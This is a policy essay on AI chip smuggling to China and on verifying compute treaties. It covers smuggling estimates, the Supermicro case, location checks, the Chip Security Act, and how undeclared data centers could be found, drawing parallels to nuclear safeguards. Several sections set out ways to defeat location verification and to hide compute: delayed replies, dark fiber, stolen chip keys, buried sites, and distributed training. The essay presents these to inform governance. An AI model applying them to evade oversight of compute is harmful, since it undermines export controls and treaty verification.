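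Epoch's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e through 2025 combines two calculations, one starting with chips that left legitimate supply chains outside China and the other with the black market inside China. Every smuggled chip has to leave those supply chains and pass through that market, so the two totals should roughly agree. Both calculations are Monte Carlo estimates, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and works out the total, to show how widely the totals vary.

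Epoch's diversion estimate starts with twelve alleged cases from indictments and press investigations, the smallest involving six chips. Together the cases come to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of that capacity. Epoch reduces this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption, which draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that about a quarter of smuggling has been detected.

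The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that a quarter of smuggled chips are detected, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose 150,000 of the alleged 282,000 H100e reached China. If those were a quarter of all smuggled chips, the total would be 600,000. At a tenth, it would be 1.5 million, and at 80 percent, less than 190,000. Epoch's full model gives a median of 530,000 and a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million, so most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate.

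For its resale estimate, Epoch multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each sells. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops the next month. Epoch assumes 38 to 150 vendors for 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It allows for larger sales from April to July 2025, when the United States also blocked the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China. Epoch then adds about a fifth for chips that bypass the vendors. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

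Epoch combines the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion side, and gets a median of 660,000 and an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined interval is narrower partly because a high draw from one model is often combined with a low draw from the other. This narrowing is justified only if the models' errors are independent, but they overlap somewhat because both models rely on some of the same journalism and the same chips, so the true range may be wider. At the median, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing capacity and 3 percent of the world's. Their share of China's capacity would be roughly a fifth at the low end of the interval and more than half at the high end.

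Two earlier estimates were lower, one by Grunewald and Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and one by Aqib Zakaria for the newsletter ChinaTalk.

| Median estimate | Earlier study | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
| H100e smuggled in 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| Chips smuggled through 2025 | 378,000 (ChinaTalk) | 466,000 |
| H100e smuggled through 2025 | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 663,000 |

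The studies' estimates are closer for the number of chips than for computing power, because Epoch assumes that smugglers carried newer models. It puts Nvidia's Blackwell generation at about half of the chips smuggled in 2025. Their agreement is weaker evidence because the studies are not independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch modeled its resale estimate on the CNAS method, so a mistake about Chinese vendors in the CNAS study would affect all three. The indictments behind Epoch's diversion estimate are the most important new evidence.

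### Chip losses beside nuclear losses

The world holds about 1,800 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. Known trafficking cases involve about 20 kilograms, or roughly 0.001 percent of that. The corresponding share for chips is 3 percent, nearly 3,000 times as high.

That ratio compares different things. Epoch's 3 percent includes an estimate of undetected smuggling, while the nuclear figure counts only known cases. Most of those cases are seizures, in which police recovered the material, whereas Epoch excludes attempts that it knows failed. Most of the world's fissile material also sits in guarded military stores and has never been for sale, while chips are legal commercial goods until they are diverted to a prohibited buyer.

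Comparing the figures on the same basis narrows the gap but does not eliminate it. If police had found only a quarter of all stolen nuclear material, the rate Epoch assumes for chips, the total stolen would be about 80 kilograms. Adding 100 kilograms for the Pennsylvania plant brings it to 180, or 0.01 percent of the stock, which is still 300 times less than the share for chips. No one knows whether a quarter is the right rate for plutonium, but the true rate would have to be far lower for the two shares to be equal.

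Percentages also don't measure how much harm each loss could do. Three percent of the world's highly enriched uranium would be enough for more than a thousand bombs, and even 0.01 percent could be enough for several. The 660,000 H100e could do about 20 of the 10^26 FLOP reference runs at once. A chip inspectorate might tolerate losses that would be disastrous in the nuclear system, but 20 simultaneous runs is probably too many for any treaty that limits training.

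### The Supermicro indictment

The largest case in Epoch's list has not been proved in court. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men connected with Supermicro, an American server maker, with conspiring to smuggle its servers to China. They include an executive and another senior employee. According to Epoch's summary, prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to an intermediary that could not have stored or used so many, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. The indictment gives a figure only for April and May 2025, when $510 million worth allegedly reached China. Epoch's estimate of the total that reached China ranges from $1.25 billion to the full $2.5 billion.

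According to Avellar and Grunewald, prosecutors also allege that the men prepared for inspectors by replacing servers that had already left for China with non-working replicas, which carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

Nuclear inspectors expect this kind of substitution. They can hold an instrument against a fuel rod to check for uranium's gamma rays, which a labeled steel bar would not emit. A switched-off server has no comparable signature. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors use serial numbers only as a first screen, then switch on some of the chips and ask each for a reply signed with its secret key.

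Inspections by the seller can fail too. Epoch's list includes 2,400 chips that a broker calling himself William arranged to supply to a Chinese appliance company. The $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly.

Nvidia's public position has changed since then. On December 3, 2026, Huang conceded to the Senate Banking Committee that smuggling was happening, Mollman reports. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of having lied when he said earlier that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion. Huang denied it. He said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after inspections left the impression that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to look at some of the boxes. His admission settles whether smuggling happens, but he did not estimate how much. In his written statement, he told the senators that no company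 could stop smuggling alone.

### Finding a chip by timing its replies

Location verification gives a chip a way to show roughly where it is. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip the same random-number challenge that an inspector could use to identify it, and times the signed reply. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so

maximum distance in kilometers = 200 × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2).

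*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, describes a chip registered in Tokyo and a landmark in Osaka. If the chip is in Tokyo, a signal between the two takes about 9.33 milliseconds there and back, which means the chip is at most 933 kilometers from Osaka. The nearest part of China is about 1,000 kilometers away, so the chip passes. If the owner has sold it to a company in Shanghai, the round trip takes 48.48 milliseconds, and the chip could be anywhere within 4,848 kilometers of Osaka, an area that includes most of China. The owner has then failed to show that the chip is outside China, which gives regulators a reason to investigate but doesn't prove the chip is there.

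Someone faking a chip's location can delay its reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light. Shanghai is about 1,370 kilometers from Osaka, so even through perfectly straight fiber a round trip would take 13.7 milliseconds, too long to match Tokyo's 9.33.

Radio and laser links through the air are faster than fiber, at about 300 kilometers per millisecond. A regulator who wanted a limit that no technology could beat would have to use that speed, and Tokyo's 9.33 milliseconds would then allow for 1,400 kilometers. Shanghai is within that distance, so a chip that really was in Tokyo would fail the check. IAPS thinks the stricter limit could wrongly flag chips in more than half of cases. A landmark in Tokyo would help, because replies from chips there would come back much sooner.

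Adding landmarks raises the cost, but not by much. IAPS estimates that a few dozen would be enough to show that chips are outside restricted countries. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research showing that fewer than 500 could locate chips well worldwide. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to develop the chips' software. Four of the racks in Megaspeed's records, at $3.5 million each, would cost more than the high estimate for a year of the network.

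Estimates of location accuracy vary with the method and the number of landmarks. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports a tracking requirement, gives a median of about 60 miles (97 kilometers). Either is accurate enough to tell whether a chip is in Kuala Lumpur or mainland China, which are about 2,000 kilometers apart. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from the Chinese border, so distinguishing it from China would require careful placement of landmarks. Neither is accurate enough to distinguish neighboring data centers, so timing cannot replace the site and rack numbers in a chip registry.

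### How to fool a location check

Satellite navigation would be more precise than timing, but IAPS cites a demonstration in which researchers faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment. Satellite reception is also poor in data centers. Timing is harder to fake, though a determined government could probably do it in some cases.

The easiest trick is to slow every reply. This makes the estimated area larger, so it might include both the permitted place and the real one. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment in which added delays moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometers with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. A fixed time limit defeats this because slow replies fail, but it also causes more false alarms, since internet traffic often takes detours. A message from Moscow to New York may pass through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki.

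Speeding up replies is more expensive and works only over short distances. A smuggler can rent dark fiber, an unused private cable that avoids the internet's delays. IAPS estimates the rent at $7,800 to $117,000 a month for a chip in Kaliningrad, Russia, that its owner claims is about 100 kilometers away in Gdansk, Poland. That is little for the owner of a large cluster. Dark fiber would not hide the location of a chip in Shanghai that is supposed to be in Singapore, because the signal would take too long to travel that far.

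Other attacks bypass the timing measurements. An attacker who controls a third of the landmarks could shift a chip's apparent position by about 700 kilometers. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could install it in a device near the landmark, and that device would then impersonate the chip while the real one worked elsewhere. The method therefore depends on how well the chip protects its key. Keeping landmarks out of China makes them safer but means fewer measurements close to the border.

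The simplest way for a smuggler to evade location verification is to keep the chip from replying. The chip will still work unless its maker has built in a way to disable it remotely. A missing reply is suspicious only if regulators know that the chip exists and where it should be, so location verification is of little use without the registry. With the registry, a smuggler would need a false location for every chip and, to fake a location in a neighboring country, a registered owner there. That would stop many private smugglers and make a government's program slower and more expensive.

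Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests for chips in a warehouse. A regulator would pick serial numbers from the registry and ask the owner to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours, too little time to retrieve them quietly from another country. Removing a few chips would not disrupt a data center much, since operators already replace faulty ones. Embassy staff would have to check for forgeries, and the request would not show where a chip went afterwards. But the method comes closest to detecting diverted chips that aren't running, and it doesn't require new hardware.

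### Nvidia's tracking requirement

On November 30, Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence software a requirement for foreign AI cloud companies. The software began in 2025 as an optional tool for monitoring chip health. According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, it estimates a chip's location from the communication delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as a website can locate a visitor from their internet address.

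Nvidia lists its product as supporting the Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H100, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Attestation, in which the chip signs evidence of its identity and software, works only on the newer two. Avellar and Grunewald report that engineers have built a rudimentary location check for the H100, so the limit seems to come from Nvidia's product rather than the chip. The lack of attestation on Hopper matters because Epoch estimates that about 83 percent of the chips smuggled in 2024 were Hoppers. The product doesn't support the older A100, which also appears in smuggling cases.

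Operators install the monitoring program on their own servers. This suits an honest company that wants to prove where its chips are, but a front company would never install it. Nvidia could notice that delivered chips had never reported in, but Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia's announcement gave no starting date, no list of chips and no consequence for refusing. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it over a network.

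Buyers may accept the tool if it helps them get chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American supplier with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would gladly promise to use it if that helped customers win approval. He was more worried that new export rules would vilify an entire region. His reaction suggests that companies would comply with the requirement to get export licenses, and that the government will determine how strict Nvidia's own tool is.

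### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering requiring such checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed its own version in March 2026. The bill would require the Commerce Department to ensure that every advanced AI chip exported from the United States, or moved again once abroad, has a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted it.

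That phrase covers more than location tracking. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists four options:

- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular certification by an American-based company that it still controls all its chips
- location checks through a landmark server
- another method that the Commerce Department approves

Commerce would choose among the options and would need to use only one. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case show how audits could fail. Certification would again leave the count to companies with an interest in the result.

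The committee's text also loosens the original bill's deadlines, as Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Commerce would have a year to impose the basic requirement, up from 180 days, and a year to require reports of suspected diversion or tampering. It would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and two more to require them, if it chose to, so those requirements might not take effect until about four years after the bill becomes law. Because the world's stock of chips is growing so fast, even the first year's delay would let many chips leave the country without any mechanism.

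Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, makes two further criticisms that nuclear experience supports. The text calls for "periodic" audits without saying they must be unannounced, and advance notice would give a cheat time to move chips. It also allows but does not require Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, even though location checks are weak without one.

Industry objects for different reasons. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandate "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.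 Still, after the H100 demonstration and Nvidia's own announcement, it is hard to argue that basic tracking is infeasible. It is still unclear whether tracking would hold up against a government that wants to defeat it.

The concern about trust has more substance. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that a government mandate would make foreign buyers suspect that Washington controls the American chips in their data centers. Supporters answer that the bill rules out the most alarming features. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside set borders. This should reassure some buyers, but it also means the bill would do little directly about a chip that has already reached China and stopped responding. Foster wants stricter legislation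 next year, under which advanced chips would need a license to operate.

In early December 2026, the Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law was inclusion in the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. It was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's version. On December 3, the day of Huang's testimony, Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott for the first time signaled support for a slate of bills to tighten chip sales to China, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The slate presumably included the Chip Security Act, but Congress had not yet released the defense bill's final text.

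## Finding undeclared data centers

Smugglers may have taken 660,000 H100e of chips to China by the end of 2025. The chips are of little use until someone puts them in racks, powers them and cools them, which gives inspectors who lost track of them another chance to find them. Nuclear inspectors took on the same kind of search after 1991.

### How hidden nuclear sites come to light

Enrichment plants are almost impossible to keep clean. When a worker connects or disconnects a cylinder of uranium gas, a little escapes and reacts with moisture in the air, forming fine particles that settle on floors, ducts and clothing. Inspectors wipe these surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratory analysts pick out single particles, often only a micrometer across. Even a uranium oxide particle that small contains about 10 billion uranium atoms, enough for a mass spectrometer to measure the share of uranium-235.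 Natural uranium is 0.7 percent uranium-235 almost everywhere, so a particle at 60 percent shows that someone enriched the uranium.

The IAEA began using these swipes routinely in 1996. The traces can survive demolition. In 2008 inspectors found particles of processed uranium at a site in Syria where Israel had bombed a building nine months earlier and the Syrian government had cleared away the ruins. But somebody has to choose the building first, because the Additional Protocol allows sampling across wide areas only if the IAEA's board approves it, and the board has not done so.

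Iraq's nuclear program shows how undeclared sites can escape detection when nobody knows where to look. Before 1991, Iraq was building calutrons while inspectors checked the declared fuel at its Tuwaitha research center. Calutrons separate lighter from heavier uranium atoms by using large magnets to bend beams of them along slightly different paths. The United States had dropped this method after the Second World War, partly because it used so much electricity, and few analysts expected anyone to revive it. American planners began the 1991 war with two nuclear targets, but inspectors later found more than twenty nuclear sites.

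Iraq's calutron plant at Tarmiya had no security fence and no visible source of heavy power. An underground cable supplied it from a 150-megawatt substation several kilometers away. A defector told American officials about the program after the war. In June 1991, inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

An exile opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, publicly revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz at a press conference in August 2002. Western intelligence services probably knew about it already. Building the plant did not itself break Iran's safeguards agreement, which at the time required a declaration only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The clearer violation was at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. Iran kept inspectors from sampling there for months in 2003 and refurbished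 the building. The inspectors' swipe samples still contained enriched uranium that matched nothing Iran had declared, and in October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas. Some of the particles had probably arrived on second-hand parts from Pakistan, so the evidence took years to interpret.

Western agencies did better with Fordow, a plant inside a mountain near Qom. They had been watching it for years when Iran reported it to the IAEA in September 2009, four days before the American, British and French leaders exposed it. None of its centrifuges was running yet. Swipes became useful later, once inspectors had regular access. In January 2023, swipes picked up uranium particles enriched to 83.7 percent, while Iran was declaring enrichment to 60 percent.

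Informants and intelligence services located these sites, and sampling then helped establish what had happened inside. Satellites alone can miss a lot. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon. No outsider had publicly identified an enrichment plant there, even though Yongbyon was one of the most photographed nuclear sites in the world.

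### Comparing the electricity

A centrifuge hall is easy to overlook partly because it uses so little power. Producing one significant quantity of 90 percent enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units of separative work, if the waste still contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. Modern commercial centrifuges use around 50 kilowatt-hours per unit. For a plant that makes one bomb's worth a year, the average power is therefore

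5,400 × 50 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 31 kilowatts.

Cruder machines could need several times as much power, but even 150 kilowatts is less than many supermarkets use. This is consistent with Kemp's description of a plant that could run on a single diesel generator.

The reference training run uses 32,000 H100s, which need about 45 megawatts. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 150 megawatts, including servers and network equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) calculates about 130 megawatts for the same number of chips from Nvidia's server specifications. For 32,000 chips, these estimates scale down to 48 and 42 megawatts.

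Server power doesn't include most of a data center's cooling. To estimate a data center's size, Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds 14 percent to server power for other computing equipment, then adds 20 to 40 percent to that total for cooling and power losses at peak demand. An eight-chip H100 server can draw 10.2 kilowatts, so a data center with 4,000 of them would need 56 to 65 megawatts.

Even at 45 megawatts, the data center uses roughly 1,500 times as much power as the centrifuge plant. Newer hardware reduces the difference. With Blackwell chips, at the earlier figures of 2.5 H100e and 1.5 to 2 kilowatts each, the same run needs 12,800 chips and 19 to 26 megawatts. That is still an industrial load, and by power use alone the data center is much easier to find than the centrifuge plant. Iraq concealed a plant with a larger power supply at Tarmiya, but commercial satellite images were much poorer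 then and few people were looking for calutrons.

### Signs of a data center

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat, so a large site needs equipment to supply power and remove heat. Cables run into a substation, where transformers reduce the voltage. Chillers or cooling towers, usually on the roof or beside the building, release the heat. Rows of diesel generators provide backup power if the grid fails.

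Building a data center also leaves evidence. It typically takes 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, during which crews clear land, pour foundations and raise steel, and local officials may issue permits. Once open, the site needs technicians because large clusters break down often, as Meta's did while training Llama 3.

Equipment orders can reveal a data center before it opens. Baker suggests monitoring purchases of data center equipment, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) proposes searching customs data for key components. A pilot project by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the research group C4ADS, described in NTI's *Signals in the Noise*, provides some evidence for this approach. It found that publicly available data could identify high-risk nuclear trade. Purchases of data center equipment are harder to interpret, though, because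 hospitals, factories and office blocks also buy chillers and transformers, whereas centrifuge parts have few innocent buyers.

Undeclared AI data centers are hard to identify because they resemble lawful businesses. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount. It also cites a US government count of 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, some as large as 500 megawatts each. These mines draw steady power day and night, as AI sites do, so a utility's records would not distinguish between them.

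AI chips also leave no trace comparable to a particle of enriched uranium. Dust from a hall where a forbidden model was trained is the same as dust from any other server room. If the owner removes the machines before inspectors arrive, they may find evidence that the building was a data center, but the building itself won't show what was computed there.

### How analysts track known sites

Epoch AI runs the most detailed public catalog of large AI data centers, the Frontier Data Centers Hub. Its researchers usually start with an announcement, a news story, an existing database or a social media post. If they know only the county, they search satellite images of it. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they found freshly cleared land and recognized the building design from an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. They look for cooling equipment,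 backup generators and a substation together, because warehouses and factories rarely have all three.

They then estimate the site's size from its cooling. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, converts the number and size of a unit's fans into the heat it can remove. The researchers multiply by the number of units and divide by an allowance for heat that doesn't come from computing equipment:

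computing power supply = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

Based on a count of seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts for a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. The water flow listed in a permit, 144,480 gallons a minute, converts to about 212 megawatts.

Such close agreement is unusual. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its estimates of computing power supply to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and product specifications allow errors of up to a factor of two. Confusing one kind of cooling with another can cause a larger error. The researchers first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

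Estimating computation from power adds another error. Epoch often infers the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time. That works for Google or Microsoft, but the owner of a secret site is unlikely to publish its purchases. Without knowing the chip type, an estimate could be far off, since 45 megawatts could run 32,000 H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each, or Blackwell chips equivalent to 56,000 to 75,000 H100s.

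Epoch AI's catalog opened in November 2025 with 13 American sites that held about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By December 3, 2026, Epoch estimated that the catalog covered 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. Much of the rest is probably at lawful sites that Epoch has not catalogued. The catalog concentrates on large facilities that opened in 2024 or later, and it may miss many sites under 100 megawatts, one of which could host the reference run.

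The cooling model also doesn't work for some large buildings. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Even a perfect estimate of a building's capacity wouldn't show who rents the chips, since cloud companies often keep those deals secret.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares companies' statements with ordinary satellite photographs. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. A satellite image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork did not appear to be nearing completion until around August. An inspectorate could use the same method to check whether a declared site was growing faster than its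 owner reported.

The study's other case is Colossus, the xAI data center in Memphis, Tennessee. The local utility had said that one new substation would supply 150 megawatts, so the analyst inferred a similar capacity for another substation of about the same size. The utility's later statements broadly confirmed this. Epoch's estimates for the site ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published figure was 300. An aircraft photographed 35 gas turbines at the site in April 2025. According to the study, xAI had been offered permits for 15 at that time.

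These are good results, but they are for sites that were already known. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find even very large data centers from scratch with photographs, because the buildings can look too generic. The Federation's author also worked on Epoch's hub, so the two projects are not independent tests of the method. Epoch's coverage figure is also limited as evidence about cheating, because most of the companies in the catalog announce their buildings and apply for permits.

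### Heat seen from orbit

Photographs of a finished building reveal little about whether it is running. Thermal cameras can help because they record the infrared radiation that warm surfaces emit. In December 2025, SatVu, a company that sells thermal images, published an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 meters (SatVu, 2025). The image showed which chillers, transformers and parts of the electrical yard were active and which were idle. The company launched another satellite with similar resolution in March 2026.

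SatVu was advertising its product, and nobody had hidden the Rockdale mine. Still, the image shows how a treaty body could notice that an officially closed data center was operating, or that a supposed warehouse was giving off far too much heat. The treaty body could not tell from such an image whether the heat came from AI chips or bitcoin machines. The image would be even harder to interpret at a factory that releases a lot of heat anyway.

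Teague and colleagues examine whether a state could secretly run 100,000 H100e in sealed capsules on the seabed. Water can hide heat almost completely, so they find that thermal detection of a working capsule is unlikely except in shallow, calm water. The state's main problem would be maintenance, because technicians could not easily reach failed cables and network parts. Construction would also attract attention, since it needs large pressure vessels and some of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships. They therefore consider the seabed a less likely hiding place than an underground site or a site on land disguised as ordinary industry.

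### Small sites

The satellite evidence becomes much weaker below around 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings from satellite images. It recognized every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed four with capacities from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten's explanation is that smaller sites need less distinctive cooling.

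| Computing capacity | Approximate power | Cooling visible outside | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Other data centers and some very large buildings |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43 percent of American commercial buildings |

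For the sites at the top of the table, cooling equipment is suspicious because the buildings are small. A site with 10,000 H100e fits in about 2,000 square meters, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. The 10-megawatt limit is a rough guide because it is based on one study with very few small sites. Intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images and other sources.

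False alarms matter as well as misses. If a program searched 100,000 large buildings and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, inspectors would have to rule out 1,000 buildings, perhaps to find one undeclared data center. They would need electricity records, sales documents or tips to shorten the list.

The reference run is currently above the 10-megawatt line, but not by much. If efficiency triples over the next year, the same run would need only 11,000 H100e, which would draw about 7 to 9 megawatts on Blackwell chips and fall below the line. A country's satellite search for dangerous data centers could therefore be reliable in 2027 but not in 2028, even if its satellites were just as good.

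Deliberate concealment raises the size of data center that could go undetected. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they expect the larger ones to be difficult to conceal. Someone could hide a data center underground or inside an industrial complex that already has a large power supply. Scher and Thiergart point out that military reactors can generate up to a few hundred megawatts, so checking the public grid could miss a data center powered by one. Extra chips could also be hidden in an undeclared room of a declared data center. To find them, Baker would check the building against its design and search for undeclared items.

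### Training spread over many sites

Small sites would matter less if each could train only a small model. A large training run normally needs very fast connections between chips. Groups of chips hold identical copies of the model, work on different batches of text, and combine their adjustments after every step. *Agora* (2026), a paper on pretraining over the internet, explains that no copy can continue until every copy has finished the step. Over an ordinary internet connection, the chips would spend most of their time waiting.

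Newer methods let each site take many training steps alone before it exchanges a compressed summary of its changes with the others. This greatly reduces traffic between sites, but the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and combining them wastes some of the work.

The largest models trained this way have grown from 10 billion weights, in the earlier INTELLECT-1 project, to 72 billion. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin et al., 2026) described the larger model in March 2026. Volunteers trained it over ordinary internet links, and it scored competitively on tests against models trained in a single data center, though those were older models such as Meta's LLaMA series.

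Covenant-72B was still far from the reference run. Training takes about six operations per weight for each fragment of text. INTELLECT-1 used a trillion fragments, and if Covenant-72B used about as many, the total was

6 × 72 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

That is less than half a percent of 10^26 FLOP, but more than 40 percent of 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban training altogether. Whether distributed training is a serious loophole therefore depends heavily on where a treaty sets its limit.

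Rahman (2026) simulates larger runs in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and finds that they could be spread over many small sites, at a cost that rises steeply toward 10^26 FLOP. Nobody has demonstrated the method at that scale, so the result depends on extrapolating from much smaller experiments. Progress in the method could also let a cheat do more than the simulations suggest.

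MIRI, where Rahman works, has changed its draft in response. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) keeps the limit of 16 H100e and adds a limit on the total memory of a cluster's chips, because memory restricts how large a model each site can hold. MIRI estimates that with this change, secretly training a frontier-scale model would cost nearly twice as much and require five times as many sites.

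A network like that would be nearly invisible to satellites but would involve many more people. MIRI expects tens of thousands of small sites, with technicians visiting each one, and considers it highly unlikely that the operation could stay secret. It also assumes governments will have located most existing chips when the treaty begins. That is a large assumption, because the count of Megaspeed's chips was still unresolved after a year. MIRI is also defending its own treaty proposal, so its confidence deserves somewhat less weight.

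### The chance of catching a covert project

Published judgments differ on how large a data center could be hidden. Rahman writes that frontier-scale data centers cannot be, while Koopmanschap and Barten allow that sites of up to 100,000 H100e might be. These views are compatible if "frontier-scale" means the largest sites of 2026, which hold a million H100e or more, but a treaty would also have to cover much smaller ones. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat satellite images and open sources as supplements to stronger checks. To find hidden sites, they look to whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies, but they say it is unclear how effective any of the three would be.

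These judgments are hard to turn into a percentage because the result depends heavily on how many people know about a secret data center and how likely each is to reveal it. Suppose each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of revealing it to a foreign government. The chance that at least one does so within a year is about 10 percent with 100 people, 63 percent with 1,000, and 95 percent with 3,000. If each person's chance is instead 1 in 10,000, the chance with 1,000 people falls to about 10 percent.

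Nobody knows the detection rate, and it surely varies between countries. Iraq's nuclear program employed thousands of people for years, yet foreign governments missed most of it until after the 1991 Gulf War. Either very few insiders talked, or foreign agencies did not recognize the value of what they heard. The known cases can't provide a rate either, because nobody knows how many sites remain undiscovered.

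Using several detection methods improves the chance of finding a site, but by less than it would if the methods were independent. Three independent methods that each have a 50 percent chance of finding a site would together find it 87.5 percent of the time. But putting the building underground makes it harder to detect in both photographs and thermal images, so these methods tend to fail together. A tip from an employee or a gap in a chip registry is more valuable because burying the building doesn't prevent either one.

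The registry also reduces the number of chips that investigators have to look for. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch's figures to trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If each is equivalent to an H100, together they could perform about 30 reference runs at once. A better inventory would reduce the number of unaccounted-for chips even if investigators found no hidden data centers.

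Once analysts suspect a site, inspectors have to go inside. The IAEA can request a special inspection of an undeclared location, but it has rarely done so, and North Korea refused one in 1993. MIRI's draft would let the United States and China demand challenge inspections. Inspectors would need to arrive quickly, because a cheat could try to move the equipment out first, as Iraq did with its calutrons. The reference run's 4,000 servers weigh about 130 kilograms each, or 520 tonnes in all, so removing them would take dozens of trucks.

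## Checking what a declared data center is computing

Inspectors who get inside a data center still have to find out what its chips are computing. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job, because uranium and plutonium carry evidence of what an operator has done to them.

### Measuring enrichment

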